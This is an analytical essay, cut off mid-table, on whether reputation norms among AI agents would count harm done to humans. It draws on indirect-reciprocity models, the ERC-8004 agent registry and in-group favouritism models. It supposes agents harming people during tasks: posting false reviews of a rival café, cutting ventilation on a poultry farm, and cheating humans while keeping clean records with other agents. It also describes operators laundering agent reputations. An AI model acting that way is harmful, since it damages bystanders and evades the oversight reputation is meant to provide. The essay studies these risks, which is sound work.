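# Whether reputation norms among AI agents would count their treatment of humans

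## How reputation sustains cooperation among strangers

Indirect reciprocity is the practice of helping those who have helped others. The help is returned by third parties who know what the helper did and prefer to deal with someone like that, rather than by the person who received it. Biologists and economists use the idea to explain cooperation in groups too large for everyone to know everyone, and online marketplaces depend on a version of it when buyers check the ratings of unfamiliar sellers. Richard Alexander, the biologist who coined the term, held that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity (quoted in Sigmund, 2013, *The basis of morality*).

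AI agents may come to rely on the same mechanism. These are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, such as buying, selling, negotiating or writing software. An agent choosing a contractor from a list of unfamiliar agents is in much the same position as the buyer, and it too can consult a record of past conduct. People then have an interest in what goes into the record. An agent with a history of cheating other agents would presumably struggle to find partners. Whether a history of cheating humans would have the same effect is much less obvious, and depends on how reputation works.

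### The donation game

Nearly all the theory is based on one simple game between a donor and a recipient. The donor can give up c points so that the recipient gains b points, where b is larger than c, or can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. Suppose b is 5 and c is 1. A donor who will never meet the recipient again does better by refusing, because refusing saves 1 point and has no other effect. But if everyone helps, each player gains 4 points over two turns, one as donor and one as recipient, rather than the zero they would get if everyone refused.

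The review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Wedekind and Milinski had Swiss students, in eight groups of ten and under pseudonyms, decide whether to give each other real money. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the receiver 4. Before choosing, the donor could see every decision the receiver had made as a donor. Sigmund, summarizing experiments of this kind, reports that players known to help others are usually more likely to get help from third parties. Willingness to help often more than doubles when players know that others will hear of their decision.

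Refusing to help in this game sounds milder than exploitation, but the arithmetic is the same. Exploitation means gaining by imposing a loss on someone who did not agree to it or was deceived about it. An agent that can gain 1 by making someone else lose 5 faces the same choice as the donor, with restraint taking the place of help.

### Partners who never meet again

The simplest solution to the dilemma is repetition. If the same two players keep meeting, each can play Tit for Tat, which means helping the first time and then doing whatever the other did last. Refusing now saves c but loses b at the next meeting, so helping is the better choice once the chance of meeting again exceeds c/b, which is one in five with the numbers above. This is direct reciprocity, and it doesn't work among strangers. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) uses a version of the game in which no player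 has the same partner twice, so a victim can never retaliate.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when self-interested agents play the donation game with ever-changing partners, and only the donor and recipient learn what the donor did, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse every time, even if the game never ends. (An equilibrium is a pattern of conduct that no agent can improve on by changing its own part in it, at any point in the game.) If everyone can see the full history, cooperation becomes possible, provided that agents care enough about later rounds. Public reports from recipients can replace full visibility if the reports are truthful. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium, however, so shared information doesn't guarantee cooperation.

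Shared information allows a third party to return help. If A helps B and C learns of it, C can later help A, even though C owes A nothing and the two may never meet again. Sigmund repeats a remark by a colleague, Haigh: "For direct reciprocity, you need a face; for indirect reciprocity, you need a name." For a software agent, the name would be a lasting identifier that other agents can look up.

### How much observers must know

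*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced the standard model of how reputation sustains cooperation. Every player starts with a score of zero, gains a point for each act of help and loses a point for each refusal. Each player also has a threshold and helps only recipients whose score reaches it. In one simulation of 100 players, with about two and a half encounters each per generation, more successful players left more offspring, who inherited their thresholds. After 166 generations, all the players had the same threshold and helped anyone whose score was not negative.

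They then cut the model down until they could solve it on paper. Reputations are now either good or bad and depend only on the player's last act as a donor. There are two kinds of player. Defectors never help. Discriminators help the good and refuse the bad, and when they do not know a recipient's reputation they give the benefit of the doubt. Let q be the chance that a discriminator does know it. Cooperation can be stable only if

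q > c/b.

A player who helps gives up 1 now and gains a good reputation. That reputation matters only if the next potential helper knows about it, which happens with probability q. If the helper knows, the player gets 5 instead of nothing, so a good reputation is worth 5q on average. Helping is therefore worthwhile when 5q exceeds 1, or when q exceeds 0.2. If potential helpers know the reputations of only one recipient in ten, a good reputation brings in 0.5 on average, which is less than the 1 given up, so a self-interested player will not help.

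This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because players also need enough rounds for reputations to matter, on average more than (bq + c)/(bq − c). If b is 5 and c is 1, the threshold is 1.5 rounds when everyone's reputation is known and 5 rounds when q is 0.3, and it grows without limit as q falls towards 0.2. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. When about ten onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, because ten onlookers are a smaller share of a larger group.

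Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, distinguish q, the chance that a player knows a partner's reputation, from the chance that anybody sees a given act. They recover Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 condition on q, and show that it also holds for norms more refined than Nowak and Sigmund's scoring. The chance of being seen doesn't affect the condition. If only one act in ten enters the record, and reputations otherwise stay as they are, each reputation lasts ten times as long. Each judgment then matters more, which exactly makes up for judgments being rarer. A system that catches few offences can therefore still deter them. However, the result requires a single record that everyone shares, and players who stay around long enough for a bad mark to hurt. Where observers each keep their own opinions, missed observations do undermine cooperation.

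These models mostly assume that strategies spread by reproduction or imitation, but AI agents are more likely to learn from their own rewards. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for such learners the condition becomes γq > c/b, where γ, from 0 to 1, is the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later. If c/b is 0.2, an agent with a γ of 0.9 needs q above about 0.22, and one with a γ of 0.5 needs q above 0.4.

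### Three ways of judging the same act

So far a good reputation has meant a record of helping, but that is only one of many reputation norms. A reputation norm is the rule observers use to assign someone a good or bad reputation based on what they did and to whom. Three norms matter most here. Under image scoring, Nowak and Sigmund's rule, helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. Under simple standing, the only bad act is refusing to help a recipient in good standing. Under stern judging, helping a recipient in bad standing is also bad. The table gives the donor's new reputation in each case.

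| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a recipient in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a recipient in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a recipient in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a recipient in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring goes wrong in the last row. Discriminators keep defectors in check by refusing to help them, but under image scoring each refusal damages the discriminator's own reputation, because observers cannot tell whether a player was refusing a defector or merely being selfish. A discriminator would therefore do better to help everybody, but defectors can easily exploit a population that does so.

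The stability conditions that Kim and Murase use make the fault exact. Let R be 1 when the norm gives the donor a good reputation and 0 when it gives a bad one. If everyone's reputation is visible, a good one is worth b. Discriminating is then the best policy only if both of these hold:

[R(help the good) − R(refuse the good)] × b > c

[R(help the bad) − R(refuse the bad)] × b < c

A helper must gain overall from helping someone with a good reputation, but not from helping someone with a bad one. Under image scoring, both brackets equal 1, so b would have to be both larger and smaller than c, which is impossible. The second bracket is 0 under simple standing and −1 under stern judging, and either value satisfies the second condition.

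Once Nowak and Sigmund allowed mutation in their simulations, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Unconditional helpers drifted in among the discriminators, defectors exploited them, and discriminators eventually drove the defectors out. The condition Nowak and Sigmund had derived by hand left out unconditional helpers. The learning result of Geng and colleagues is similarly limited, since it concerns image scoring among agents that always refuse bad recipients and have only to learn how to treat good ones. Panchanathan and Boyd, in *A tale of two defectors* (2003), showed that once players make occasional errors, image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity at all, while a norm based on standing can.

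If observers may consider the donor's act and the earlier reputations of donor and recipient, there are 256 possible rules of judgment. Only eight of them, known as the leading eight, keep a population cooperative and resistant to invasion by other strategies. According to Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, the eight share four properties. A good donor stays good by helping a good recipient, any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good, and a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. Only two of the eight, simple standing and stern judging, ignore the donor's earlier reputation.

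Pacheco and colleagues simulated competition between 64 tribes of 64 members each. Each tribe had one norm, and the loser of a conflict shifted its norm towards the winner's. Stern judging won whatever form the conflicts took. In a separate comparison of individual norms, image scoring did considerably worse than the rest.

With this improvement, an observer judging a refusal must also know the recipient's standing, which may depend on how the recipient treated somebody else and on that person's standing. Sigmund doubts that people ordinarily know enough about one another to do this. It might be easier for software with access to a shared database.

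### Recipients from outside the population

All these models assume that recipients will later be donors. Nowak and Sigmund pair players at random from one population. Even in the model with 64 tribes, members help or refuse only others in their own tribe, and the tribes meet only to fight. Sigmund finds the assumption of a single, well-mixed population remarkable, given that Alexander saw morality as "within-group cooperativeness in the context of between-group competition". Social scientists call those whom an observer classes as members of its own group the in-group, and everyone else the out-group. The basic theory of reputation includes only an in-group, so it does not address what happens to recipients outside it, though later models do divide the population.

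Reputation is becoming a practical matter among AI agents. People are handing more of their decisions to AI, and Zhu and colleagues expect agents to deal with one another in open systems where two agents may never meet again. They therefore built a channel that lets agents gossip about one another. Every donor and recipient in their donation game is an agent. Outside the game, the same agents will also sell to people and bargain with them.

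Image scoring, the crudest of the three norms in the table, ignores who the recipient is, so it would protect a human as well as it protects an agent, as long as observers recorded the encounter. Simple standing and stern judging are sounder, but they require the recipient to have a standing, and a human who has never been a donor in the agents' system has none. If observers treated such a person as good, an agent that cheated the person would lose its reputation. If they treated the person as bad, simple standing would excuse the cheating, and stern judging would mark down an agent that behaved decently. If they left the encounter out of the record, an agent that treated the person decently would lose 1 and gain nothing in return.

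Kim and Murase's model includes recipients whose reputation is unknown, and every norm that keeps the population fully cooperative requires donors to help them as they would help those with a good reputation. But these recipients are ordinary members whose reputation happens to be unavailable in that round, and who will be donors again later. The requirement follows from the demand that members cooperate fully with one another, so it does not apply to a recipient who was never a member.

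## Being rated, giving reports and being counted

A human outside the agents' system has no reputation in it, but that does not settle whether agents would mark one another down for cheating that human. Having a reputation is only one of three roles a party can have in a reputation system. A party has a reputation if others keep and consult a record of its conduct. It can report if observers accept what it tells them about the conduct of others. It is counted if how an actor treats it can change the actor's reputation.

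In the donation game every player is rated, gives reports and is counted, so the models work without separating these roles. In other settings, someone can have one role without another. Agents could score human customers on whether they pay on time but ignore all their complaints. They could trust a human engineer's reports about which agents crash but think no worse of an agent for deceiving the engineer. A dog can't tell the neighbours anything, but they may still think less of an owner who beats it if one of them sees it happen.

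Being counted is also different from mattering morally. A being matters morally to an observer if the observer treats its interests as mattering for their own sake, and the set of such beings is the observer's moral circle. Agents might avoid a partner that cheats humans only because they expect it to cheat them next, in which case they count humans without caring about them. Conversely, agents that cared a good deal about humans might share a register that recorded only late deliveries, not how agents treated humans.

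Humans can also have legal protection without reputation norms among agents counting how they are treated. A court can fine an agent's operator whether or not the agent's reputation among other agents suffers, and the operator may pay the fine and lose no business. Nor do such norms have to count humans for an agent to value them as partners. An agent may treat a regular customer well to keep their business, but that is direct reciprocity, which ends once the agent expects no more orders.

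### Four victims

Suppose a restaurant hires an agent to bring in more diners, and the agent posts false reviews of the café across the street.

The restaurant's owner is a human customer. If the agent overcharges, the owner knows which agent it was, has a receipt, and can probably leave a rating, as on any online marketplace. Other agents may never rate the owner. The owner is counted if the complaint would put off later customers, especially other agents.

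The café's owner is in a worse position. They bought nothing, so they have no receipt, and they may not know which agent wrote the reviews. Meanwhile the restaurant is filling up, and its owner gives the agent top marks. Where only customers can report, harm to a bystander may therefore go unrecorded and can even improve the agent's reputation, because the harm is part of what the customer is paying for.

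The café's owner might then get an agent too, to deal with suppliers and bookings. If a supplier's agent cheats the owner's agent, the record shows one agent cheating another, which indirectly protects the owner. But this protection covers only dealings that go through the owner's agent, and the false reviews did not. The owner's agent also decides what to report, so the owner would need another way to complain about the agent itself. If observers count only harm to agents, the same trick played on a neighbour without an agent would not go on the record.

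An animal cannot build a reputation of the relevant kind or report how it is treated. If an agent running a poultry farm cuts the ventilation to save electricity, the birds depend on a vet, an inspector or a temperature sensor for evidence of the harm. Observers could still count the birds by lowering the agent's rating when that evidence arrives. Courts once barred some people from testifying, and those people also depended on a witness the court would hear. The café's owner, unlike the birds, can make a report, but it does little good if nobody accepts it.

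### When reputation deters exploitation

A simple calculation shows how these places affect an agent's incentives. Suppose an agent can gain g by exploiting someone. Let q be the chance that a report of this reaches the agent's future partners in a form they accept. Let L be the value of the cooperation the agent would lose if those partners treated the act as seriously as they would if the victim were a fully counted member. Let w be the weight the norm gives this kind of victim, from 0 (not counted) to 1 (fully counted).

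If a report gets through, the agent loses w × L. A report gets through with probability q, so the average loss is q × w × L. An agent that cares only about its own gains, and has no other reason to hold back, is deterred only if

q × w × L > g.

This becomes Nowak and Sigmund's condition that q must exceed c/b when w is 1, g is the donor's saving c, and L is the benefit b. Their condition has no w because their players all belong to one population.

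If g = 2, L = 20 and q = 0.3, an agent that exploits a fully counted agent gains 2 but loses 6 on average, so it ends up worse off. If it exploits a human, it loses 6w on average, which exceeds the gain of 2 only if w is above one third. If w is a quarter, the agent does best by dealing honestly with other agents and cheating humans, and its record among agents may look excellent.

Better observation can make up for a low weight, but only to a point. With w at 0.25, raising q from 0.3 to 1 lifts the agent's average loss from 1.5 to 5, which is more than the 2 it gains. If w is below 0.1, the agent loses less than it gains even if exposure is certain. And if q is 0 because nobody accepts the victim's report and nobody else saw the act, even a norm that counts humans in full will not protect the victim.

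The weight w can be the same whether all partners mildly disapprove of cheating humans or a large minority refuses to deal with anyone who does it and the rest are indifferent. If that minority would provide a third of the agent's future business, w is one third, just short of what the example requires.

This is an illustration rather than an estimate. It treats q and w as independent, which they probably aren't, because witnesses who care little about a kind of victim will rarely report the harm. Still, it separates two questions about any real system: can a harmed human get a report to the agent's future partners, and would those partners act on it?

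### Who may report under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback about them on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. It describes three registries, for identities, feedback, and independent checks of an agent's work. Successive versions have had quite different rules about who may give feedback.

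The August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required all participants to register as agents. Each had a number, a blockchain address and a web domain with a machine-readable description of itself. A human customer could take part only by registering as an agent or working through one. When an agent accepted a task, it authorised the client agent to give feedback afterwards. Registering would not have allowed the café's owner to report the offending agent, because that agent had accepted no task from the café and so would never have authorised its feedback.

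A later 2025 draft on Ethereum's site for such standards no longer required clients to register. Instead, the agent signed a permission for a client's address, which could belong to a "human or agent", and the client could then post a score from 0 to 100. The permission expired on a set date and limited the number of reports. A human customer could therefore complain directly, but a bystander still needed the signature of the agent that had done the harm.

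That draft did let anyone attach a response to existing feedback. Its examples are an agent showing that it had made a refund and a data service marking a review as spam. The café's owner could have attached a complaint to the restaurant's glowing review, but a response carried no score, so it would not have changed the agent's average. The café's owner could not have used the registry of independent checks instead, because only the agent's owner or operator could request a check.

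In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one contributor asked to remove the requirement that customers get an agent's permission before rating it, arguing that it discouraged feedback without improving it. The requirement was meant to limit Sybil identities, which are many false identities run by one party to inflate or damage a reputation. But a dishonest agent can sign permissions for its own false customers, so the requirement could hardly limit them. It also meant that an honest agent's critics had to ask that agent for permission before rating it.

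The version that went live in January 2026 requires no such permission. Any address may rate an agent except those of its owner and approved operators, and reviewers need not show that they have dealt with the agent (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). So the café's owner can now file a report directly with a blockchain account, the agent's number and a few cents at most for the fee.

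Getting anyone to read the report is harder. The registry will calculate an agent's average score only for a reader who supplies a list of reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, the current specification requires the list because an average over all reviewers is easy to fill with false identities. The Docs.rs documentation for *erc8004 0.4.0*, a software package that connects to the live registry, confirms that posting feedback takes no authorisation and that the list of reviewers must not be empty. A reader could request every reviewer's address and list them all, but the average would then include the false identities.

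| Version | Who may give feedback | Can the café's owner file a report? | Does it affect the score a reader sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 draft | Registered agents that the rated agent has authorised | No | No |
| Later 2025 draft | Humans or agents that the rated agent has authorised | Only as a response to someone else's feedback | No |
| Live version, 2026 | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators | Yes | Only if the reader lists the owner's address |

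Readers are unlikely to list the address of a café owner they have never heard of. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, which explains how to use the standard, expects most readers to rely on reviewers with reputations of their own or on trusted services, such as companies that test whether agents are online. In practice, someone may need a reputation as a reporter before readers accept their reports.

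People have some ways to get their feedback counted. The same guide suggests that online catalogues of agents could let logged-in users give star ratings and publish them to the registry, where other catalogues could use them. A person without a known address might then have their rating counted through a well-known catalogue. The blockchain company QuickNode runs a site that calculates its own scores from the registry. According to QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), anybody with a wallet may report, but the site's formula penalises feedback from wallets with little history. This is a sensible precaution against false identities, but it also penalises feedback from people who open their first wallet to complain.

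A report that readers see may still not count. The registry stores a number and up to two free-text labels, and each reader decides which labels matter. Xiong and colleagues found labels for trust, quality and response time on Ethereum, for personality and knowledge on another network, and for counterparty risk on a third. A label such as "safety", which QuickNode's page lists among the common ones, could cover the false reviews, but a buyer who looks only at speed would never see it. The live registry therefore has no reputation norm of its own. It lets humans file reports, with limits, and leaves readers to set w.

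### What the registry has recorded so far

To find out whether the records are useful, Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback entry on the three blockchains with the most activity, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also retrieved the files the entries linked to and traced payments to agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
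| Identities with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of adding one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

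Most of the registered identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description of the agent. Registration has continued to grow, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026. However, the number of identities is a poor guide to how many agents are at work.

The great majority of reviewers on Base had apparently bought nothing from agents there, at least by the usual route. Xiong and colleagues checked this because the lack of proof could mean only that honest customers don't bother to attach receipts. They looked for the kind of digital-dollar transfer that a purchase there normally involves. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent one, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

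Faking a reputation costs almost nothing. If a buyer requires an average above 90, one extra top rating is enough for the median agent on each network to qualify. Because the registry takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a score, a single entry can also ruin an agent's average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

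The figures for Sybil identities are less certain than the rest. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had first received money from the same account. Unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place, so a shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Other patterns also suggest it. Groups of linked reviewers went through long lists of agents giving the same scores under the same labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

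False reviews can also lower an agent's score. Among agents that still had feedback after the flagged records were removed, those records had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The lower scores may not be sabotage, since most ratings on BNB Smart Chain fell between 70 and 80 and look machine-generated. But a reader who knows that anyone can buy a damaging report for less than a cent has good reason to disregard a complaint from an unknown address, including a true one from the café's owner.

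The payments also give an idea of how much an agent stands to lose. Among agents on Base whose income could be traced, the median had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. If future income resembled past income, L for the median agent would be about 70 cents. That agent would profit from any exploitation worth more than that, even if every future partner learned of it and counted the victim in full.

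It is doubtful that the agents are judging one another at all. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, examined feedback on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that most of it came from ordinary accounts and very little from other agents. About 95% of the 34,019 registered agents were inactive. An ordinary account can belong to a person or a program, so the source of the feedback doesn't show that humans are doing the judging either. The registry is good evidence of how reporting rules treat a bystander, but not yet of how much weight agents would give to a bystander's loss.

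### Shutting out false reports without shutting out bystanders

Accepting feedback only from parties to a real transaction would exclude most false reviewers, but it would also exclude the café's owner, because the harm to her business didn't involve a payment. Xiong and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind, in which each record refers to something a reader can verify, such as a completed payment or an attested task.

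Zhang and colleagues have built a stricter system on the same principle. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to certain others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects payer and payee. The payment reserves that capacity, which becomes available again if the payer is satisfied and is permanently lost if not. If two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to a cheat, honest agents can have at most 20 units at risk, however many false identities the cheat creates behind those two links. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities.

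But only the payer and the payee can give feedback. When the restaurant reports that it is satisfied, the capacity behind the promoting agent becomes free for its next job. The system limits what paying agents can lose to a dishonest seller, but its calculation leaves out the café's loss.

A third design aims to protect reviewers from retaliation. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) points out that the live registry requires readers to name reviewers, so a powerful company can identify its critics and put pressure on them. It proposes letting reviewers prove cryptographically that they had a genuine dealing with the agent and have not already reported on it, without revealing who they are. This would help a human customer who fears retaliation, but not a bystander, who has no dealing to prove.

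The same proposal recommends personhood credentials for agents that act on someone's behalf. These certify that a real person is behind an agent without revealing who. Similar credentials could presumably accompany complaints, and would show that a hundred complaints came from a hundred people rather than from one person with a hundred accounts, though not that the complaints were true.

Keeping out false reports conflicts with hearing bystanders because a purchase is used as the test of a genuine report, but other evidence could serve. One contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion suggested that agents put down a deposit when they register. Negative feedback from a client would start an arbitration, perhaps before a human jury, and the client would receive part of the deposit if the complaint was upheld. If such a procedure were open to people who are not clients, the café's owner could prove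 the harm without proving a purchase. Xiong and colleagues suggest a more modest option. If mandatory proof is impractical at first, the registry could count reports with and without evidence separately, so bystanders' complaints would stay visible but be trusted less.

### Agents made of replaceable parts

A more basic objection is that reputation cannot discipline these agents, whoever the victim is. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation works only under eight conditions. The rated identity must last, and its past conduct must predict its future conduct. The same parties must keep interacting, remember what happened, and be able to observe or learn of one another's conduct. Losing a good reputation must harm whoever loses it, a new identity must be hard to get, and onlookers must learn from seeing offenders punished.

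People meet these conditions well enough because each has one body, which others recognise and nobody can copy. An agent built on a language model combines a model, written instructions, a memory, tools and the software that connects them. Its operator can change any of these without changing the agent's name. Even a small change may matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that giving a model a different persona can make its output up to six times as toxic. An agent's record under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct under another.

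They describe three ways to launder a reputation. An operator can put a different model or different instructions behind a trusted name. An operator can also drop a name with a bad record and start an identical agent under a new one. Or someone can copy a well-regarded agent, alter the copy, and use its resemblance to the original to gain trust. One of their examples is ERC-8004, which ties an agent's identity to a blockchain wallet, so the record stays in place when the software behind the wallet changes. Each identity in the registry is also a transferable token, so a good record can presumably be sold with it.

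Dropping a bad name does the most direct damage to deterrence. Let R be the cost of building an equally good reputation under a new name, including the business lost in the meantime. When a report gets through, an operator that can walk away loses w × L or R, whichever is smaller, so the condition becomes

q × (the smaller of w × L and R) > g.

In the earlier example g was 2 and L was 20. If R is only 1, an agent still gains from exploitation even when every partner hears of it and counts the victim in full. Partners can raise R by treating all newcomers with suspicion until they have proved themselves. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Friedman and Resnick that no arrangement does better than this when new names are free. But if readers apply the same suspicion to reporters, they will also distrust a person who appears once, under an unfamiliar name, to report that an agent harmed them.

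The requirement that losing a good reputation must hurt is harder to accept as it stands. Hu and colleagues take it to mean that the agent must feel the loss, as people feel exclusion. But deterrence only requires that whatever determines the agent's conduct responds when others cooperate less. The learning agents that Geng and colleagues modelled respond to lower rewards, with no assumption that they feel anything, and an operator whose income drops has a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions.

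Hu and colleagues accept that making the operator answer for the agent works for today's hosted services, which have identifiable operators. They think it works less well as agents delegate to other agents, since the human at the end of the chain takes the blame despite having had little control. It fails altogether for an agent with nobody behind it, such as one created by another agent or abandoned by its owner while still running. They expect these kinds of agents to become more common.

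They also face the objection that companies have no bodies and yet have reputations. They answer that people stand behind a company: shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. But this answer concedes much of the objection, because a company can replace its staff, premises and products one by one and still have a name worth protecting, provided that someone loses when the name suffers. The same should be true of an agent with a firm behind it, and reputation might also attach to the developer or the model, which outlast any one agent's name. The argument is therefore strongest against agents that no one is accountable for.

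Hu and colleagues want controls that act before harm is done, instead of reputation. One would cryptographically tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. This would stop an operator from quietly replacing the system behind a trusted name. But an agent with a bad record might erase it by making a small change to itself, unless partners treated agents without a record as a poor risk.

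The other controls are to monitor each agent continuously against its declared specification and to restrict or shut down any agent that departs from it. This monitoring doesn't depend on a complaint from the café's owner or on what future partners think of humans. But someone still has to decide which conduct the specification rules out. If it covers only the quality of service to the customer, an agent can post false reviews of the café and still meet its specification by filling the restaurant as promised.

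## Reputation models in which outsiders go unprotected

Even if a register of agents stores an outsider's complaint, every reader can ignore it. Models of reputation in divided populations help show which ways of treating outsiders could last once members adopted them. The outsiders in these models belong to other groups of the same kind, so they are only a rough stand-in for humans among AI agents. Exclusion arises in the models in two ways. Members may judge the same act by different rules depending on whether the recipient is a fellow member or an outsider. Or they may apply one rule to everybody and still come to think badly of outsiders, because each group keeps its own records.

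### A separate rule for outsiders

Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, modelled infinitely many groups of infinite size, so that no two players meet twice and no single player can change a group's reputation. A donor and recipient belong to the same group with probability r. Members of a group know one another's personal reputations, but they know an outsider only by the reputation of the outsider's group, so they treat a blameless stranger from a group in bad standing as bad. Masuda based this assumption on social psychology experiments, which suggest that people see members of other groups as more alike than they are.

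Three rules of judgment operate at once. A home rule sets how members judge a fellow member, the donor, who helps or refuses someone in the group. A border rule sets how they judge a donor who helps or refuses an outsider. Both affect the donor's personal reputation. An outside rule sets how other groups judge the donor's whole group when one of its members deals with an outsider. A double standard exists when the home and border rules differ.

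Each rule classes the donor as good or bad in four cases, since the donor can help or refuse and the recipient can be in good or bad standing. That allows 16 versions of each rule and 4,096 combinations of the three rules. Donors can help all members, none, only the good or only the bad, and they have the same four options towards outsiders, which makes 16 ways to behave. Together these give 65,536 pairs of behaviour and norm.

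For each pair, Masuda asked whether a single deviant could earn more than everyone else by behaving differently. Universal refusal is stable under every norm, but it earns nothing. Leaving aside pairs that merely swap the labels "good" and "bad", Masuda found 588 stable pairs with a positive payoff. All of them require

b × r > c.

A member who wrongly refuses to help saves c but gets a bad personal reputation. This hurts the member only if the next potential helper is from the same group, which has probability r, because a donor from another group looks only at the group's reputation. The expected loss is therefore b × r. If b is 3 and c is 1, the loss exceeds the saving only when more than a third of all dealings take place inside the group. Masuda points out that r plays the same role as q in Nowak and Sigmund's condition, since both are the probability that a donor sees the recipient's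 own reputation.

A pattern that resists lone deviants might still lose to a whole group that behaves differently. Masuda tested for this, and 440 of the 588 pairs survived. In 270 of those, members always help one another, but these 270 pairs differ in how members treat outsiders.

| Outcome | Help to outsiders | Average payoff | Payoff if b = 3, c = 1, r = 0.9 | Stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
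| Full cooperation | Always | b − c | 2.0 | 18 |
| Partial favouritism | Half the time | (b − c)(1 + r)/2 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Perfect favouritism | Never | (b − c)r | 1.8 | 240 |

Many of the 240 pairs counted under exclusion in the last column differ only in how observers would judge acts that nobody performs, such as helping an outsider in a population where no one does. Masuda also did not model how norms arise or spread. The counts of 240 and 18 therefore don't show how likely a real population is to exclude outsiders.

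The payoffs are more informative. If a share r of dealings is internal, shutting outsiders out completely lowers each member's payoff by a proportion 1 − r compared with full cooperation. When nine dealings in ten are internal, the payoff falls only from 2.0 to 1.8. If half of all dealings crossed group lines, it would fall to 1.0, and members would have a strong reason to want a different norm. For AI agents, r would be the share of their dealings that are with other agents, so they lose less by excluding humans as that share grows.

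Perfect favouritism requires only that the border rule let a member refuse to help an outsider and keep a good reputation. Members don't have to dislike outsiders. Exclusion is stable whether helping an outsider counts as good or bad under the rule, because a member who helps one loses c and gains nothing in return. If w is the weight that a norm gives to a victim, w = 0 is enough for perfect favouritism.

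Under full cooperation, by contrast, members lower a fellow member's reputation for refusing to help an outsider in good standing, even though the refusal did not directly harm them. Masuda attributes this to the damage such refusals would do to the whole group's reputation with other groups. This is a form of in-group policing, in which a group punishes its own members for wronging outsiders.

Partial favouritism arises when other groups use a crude rule that marks a group down whenever one of its members refuses to help anybody, even someone from a group in bad standing. Members help outsiders from good groups and refuse those from bad ones, so each group takes on the standing of the last group it dealt with. Errors are as likely to turn a good group bad as a bad group good, so in the long run half the groups are in bad standing and members refuse half the outsiders they meet.

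### Why a single rule removes the favouritism

Suppose everyone has to use one rule in all three places. To keep members helping one another, the rule must count refusing a recipient in good standing as bad. Refusing someone from an outside group in good standing then also counts as bad, so perfect favouritism is no longer stable. The rule must also count refusing a recipient in bad standing as good, or groups will lose their standing through justified refusals, as they do under partial favouritism. Simple standing and stern judging meet both requirements. Full cooperation is stable under either rule, while neither kind of favouritism is.

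Favouritism can survive even when two of the rules agree. It can be partial if members judge the treatment of insiders and outsiders by the same rule but other groups use a cruder one, and perfect if the border and outside rules agree but the home rule differs.

Masuda concludes that urging players to be kinder to outsiders will not work unless observers also change how they judge, because full cooperation and favouritism are never stable under the same norm. The same would presumably hold for AI agents. A developer could train an agent to deal honestly with people, but if other agents gave it no credit for this, its honesty would put it at a disadvantage, and it might lose business to less honest competitors.

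### Separate records and no prejudice

Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, removed the double standard and found that favouritism still arose. In their model, all donors help recipients in good standing and refuse those in bad standing, regardless of group, and all observers judge everyone by the same rule. The groups differ only in the records they use. Each group has one observer, who keeps a record of everyone in the population, and the group's members consult only that record. Observers occasionally record the wrong mark, independently of one another.

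Let e be the error rate and r, as before, the share of dealings inside the group. Under simple standing, the proportion of outsiders whom a group's record shows as good is approximately

1 − e(1 + r)/r.

When the error rate is 0.01 and 80% of dealings are internal, this proportion is 1 − 0.0225, or about 98%. Under stern judging, it is one half.

| | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
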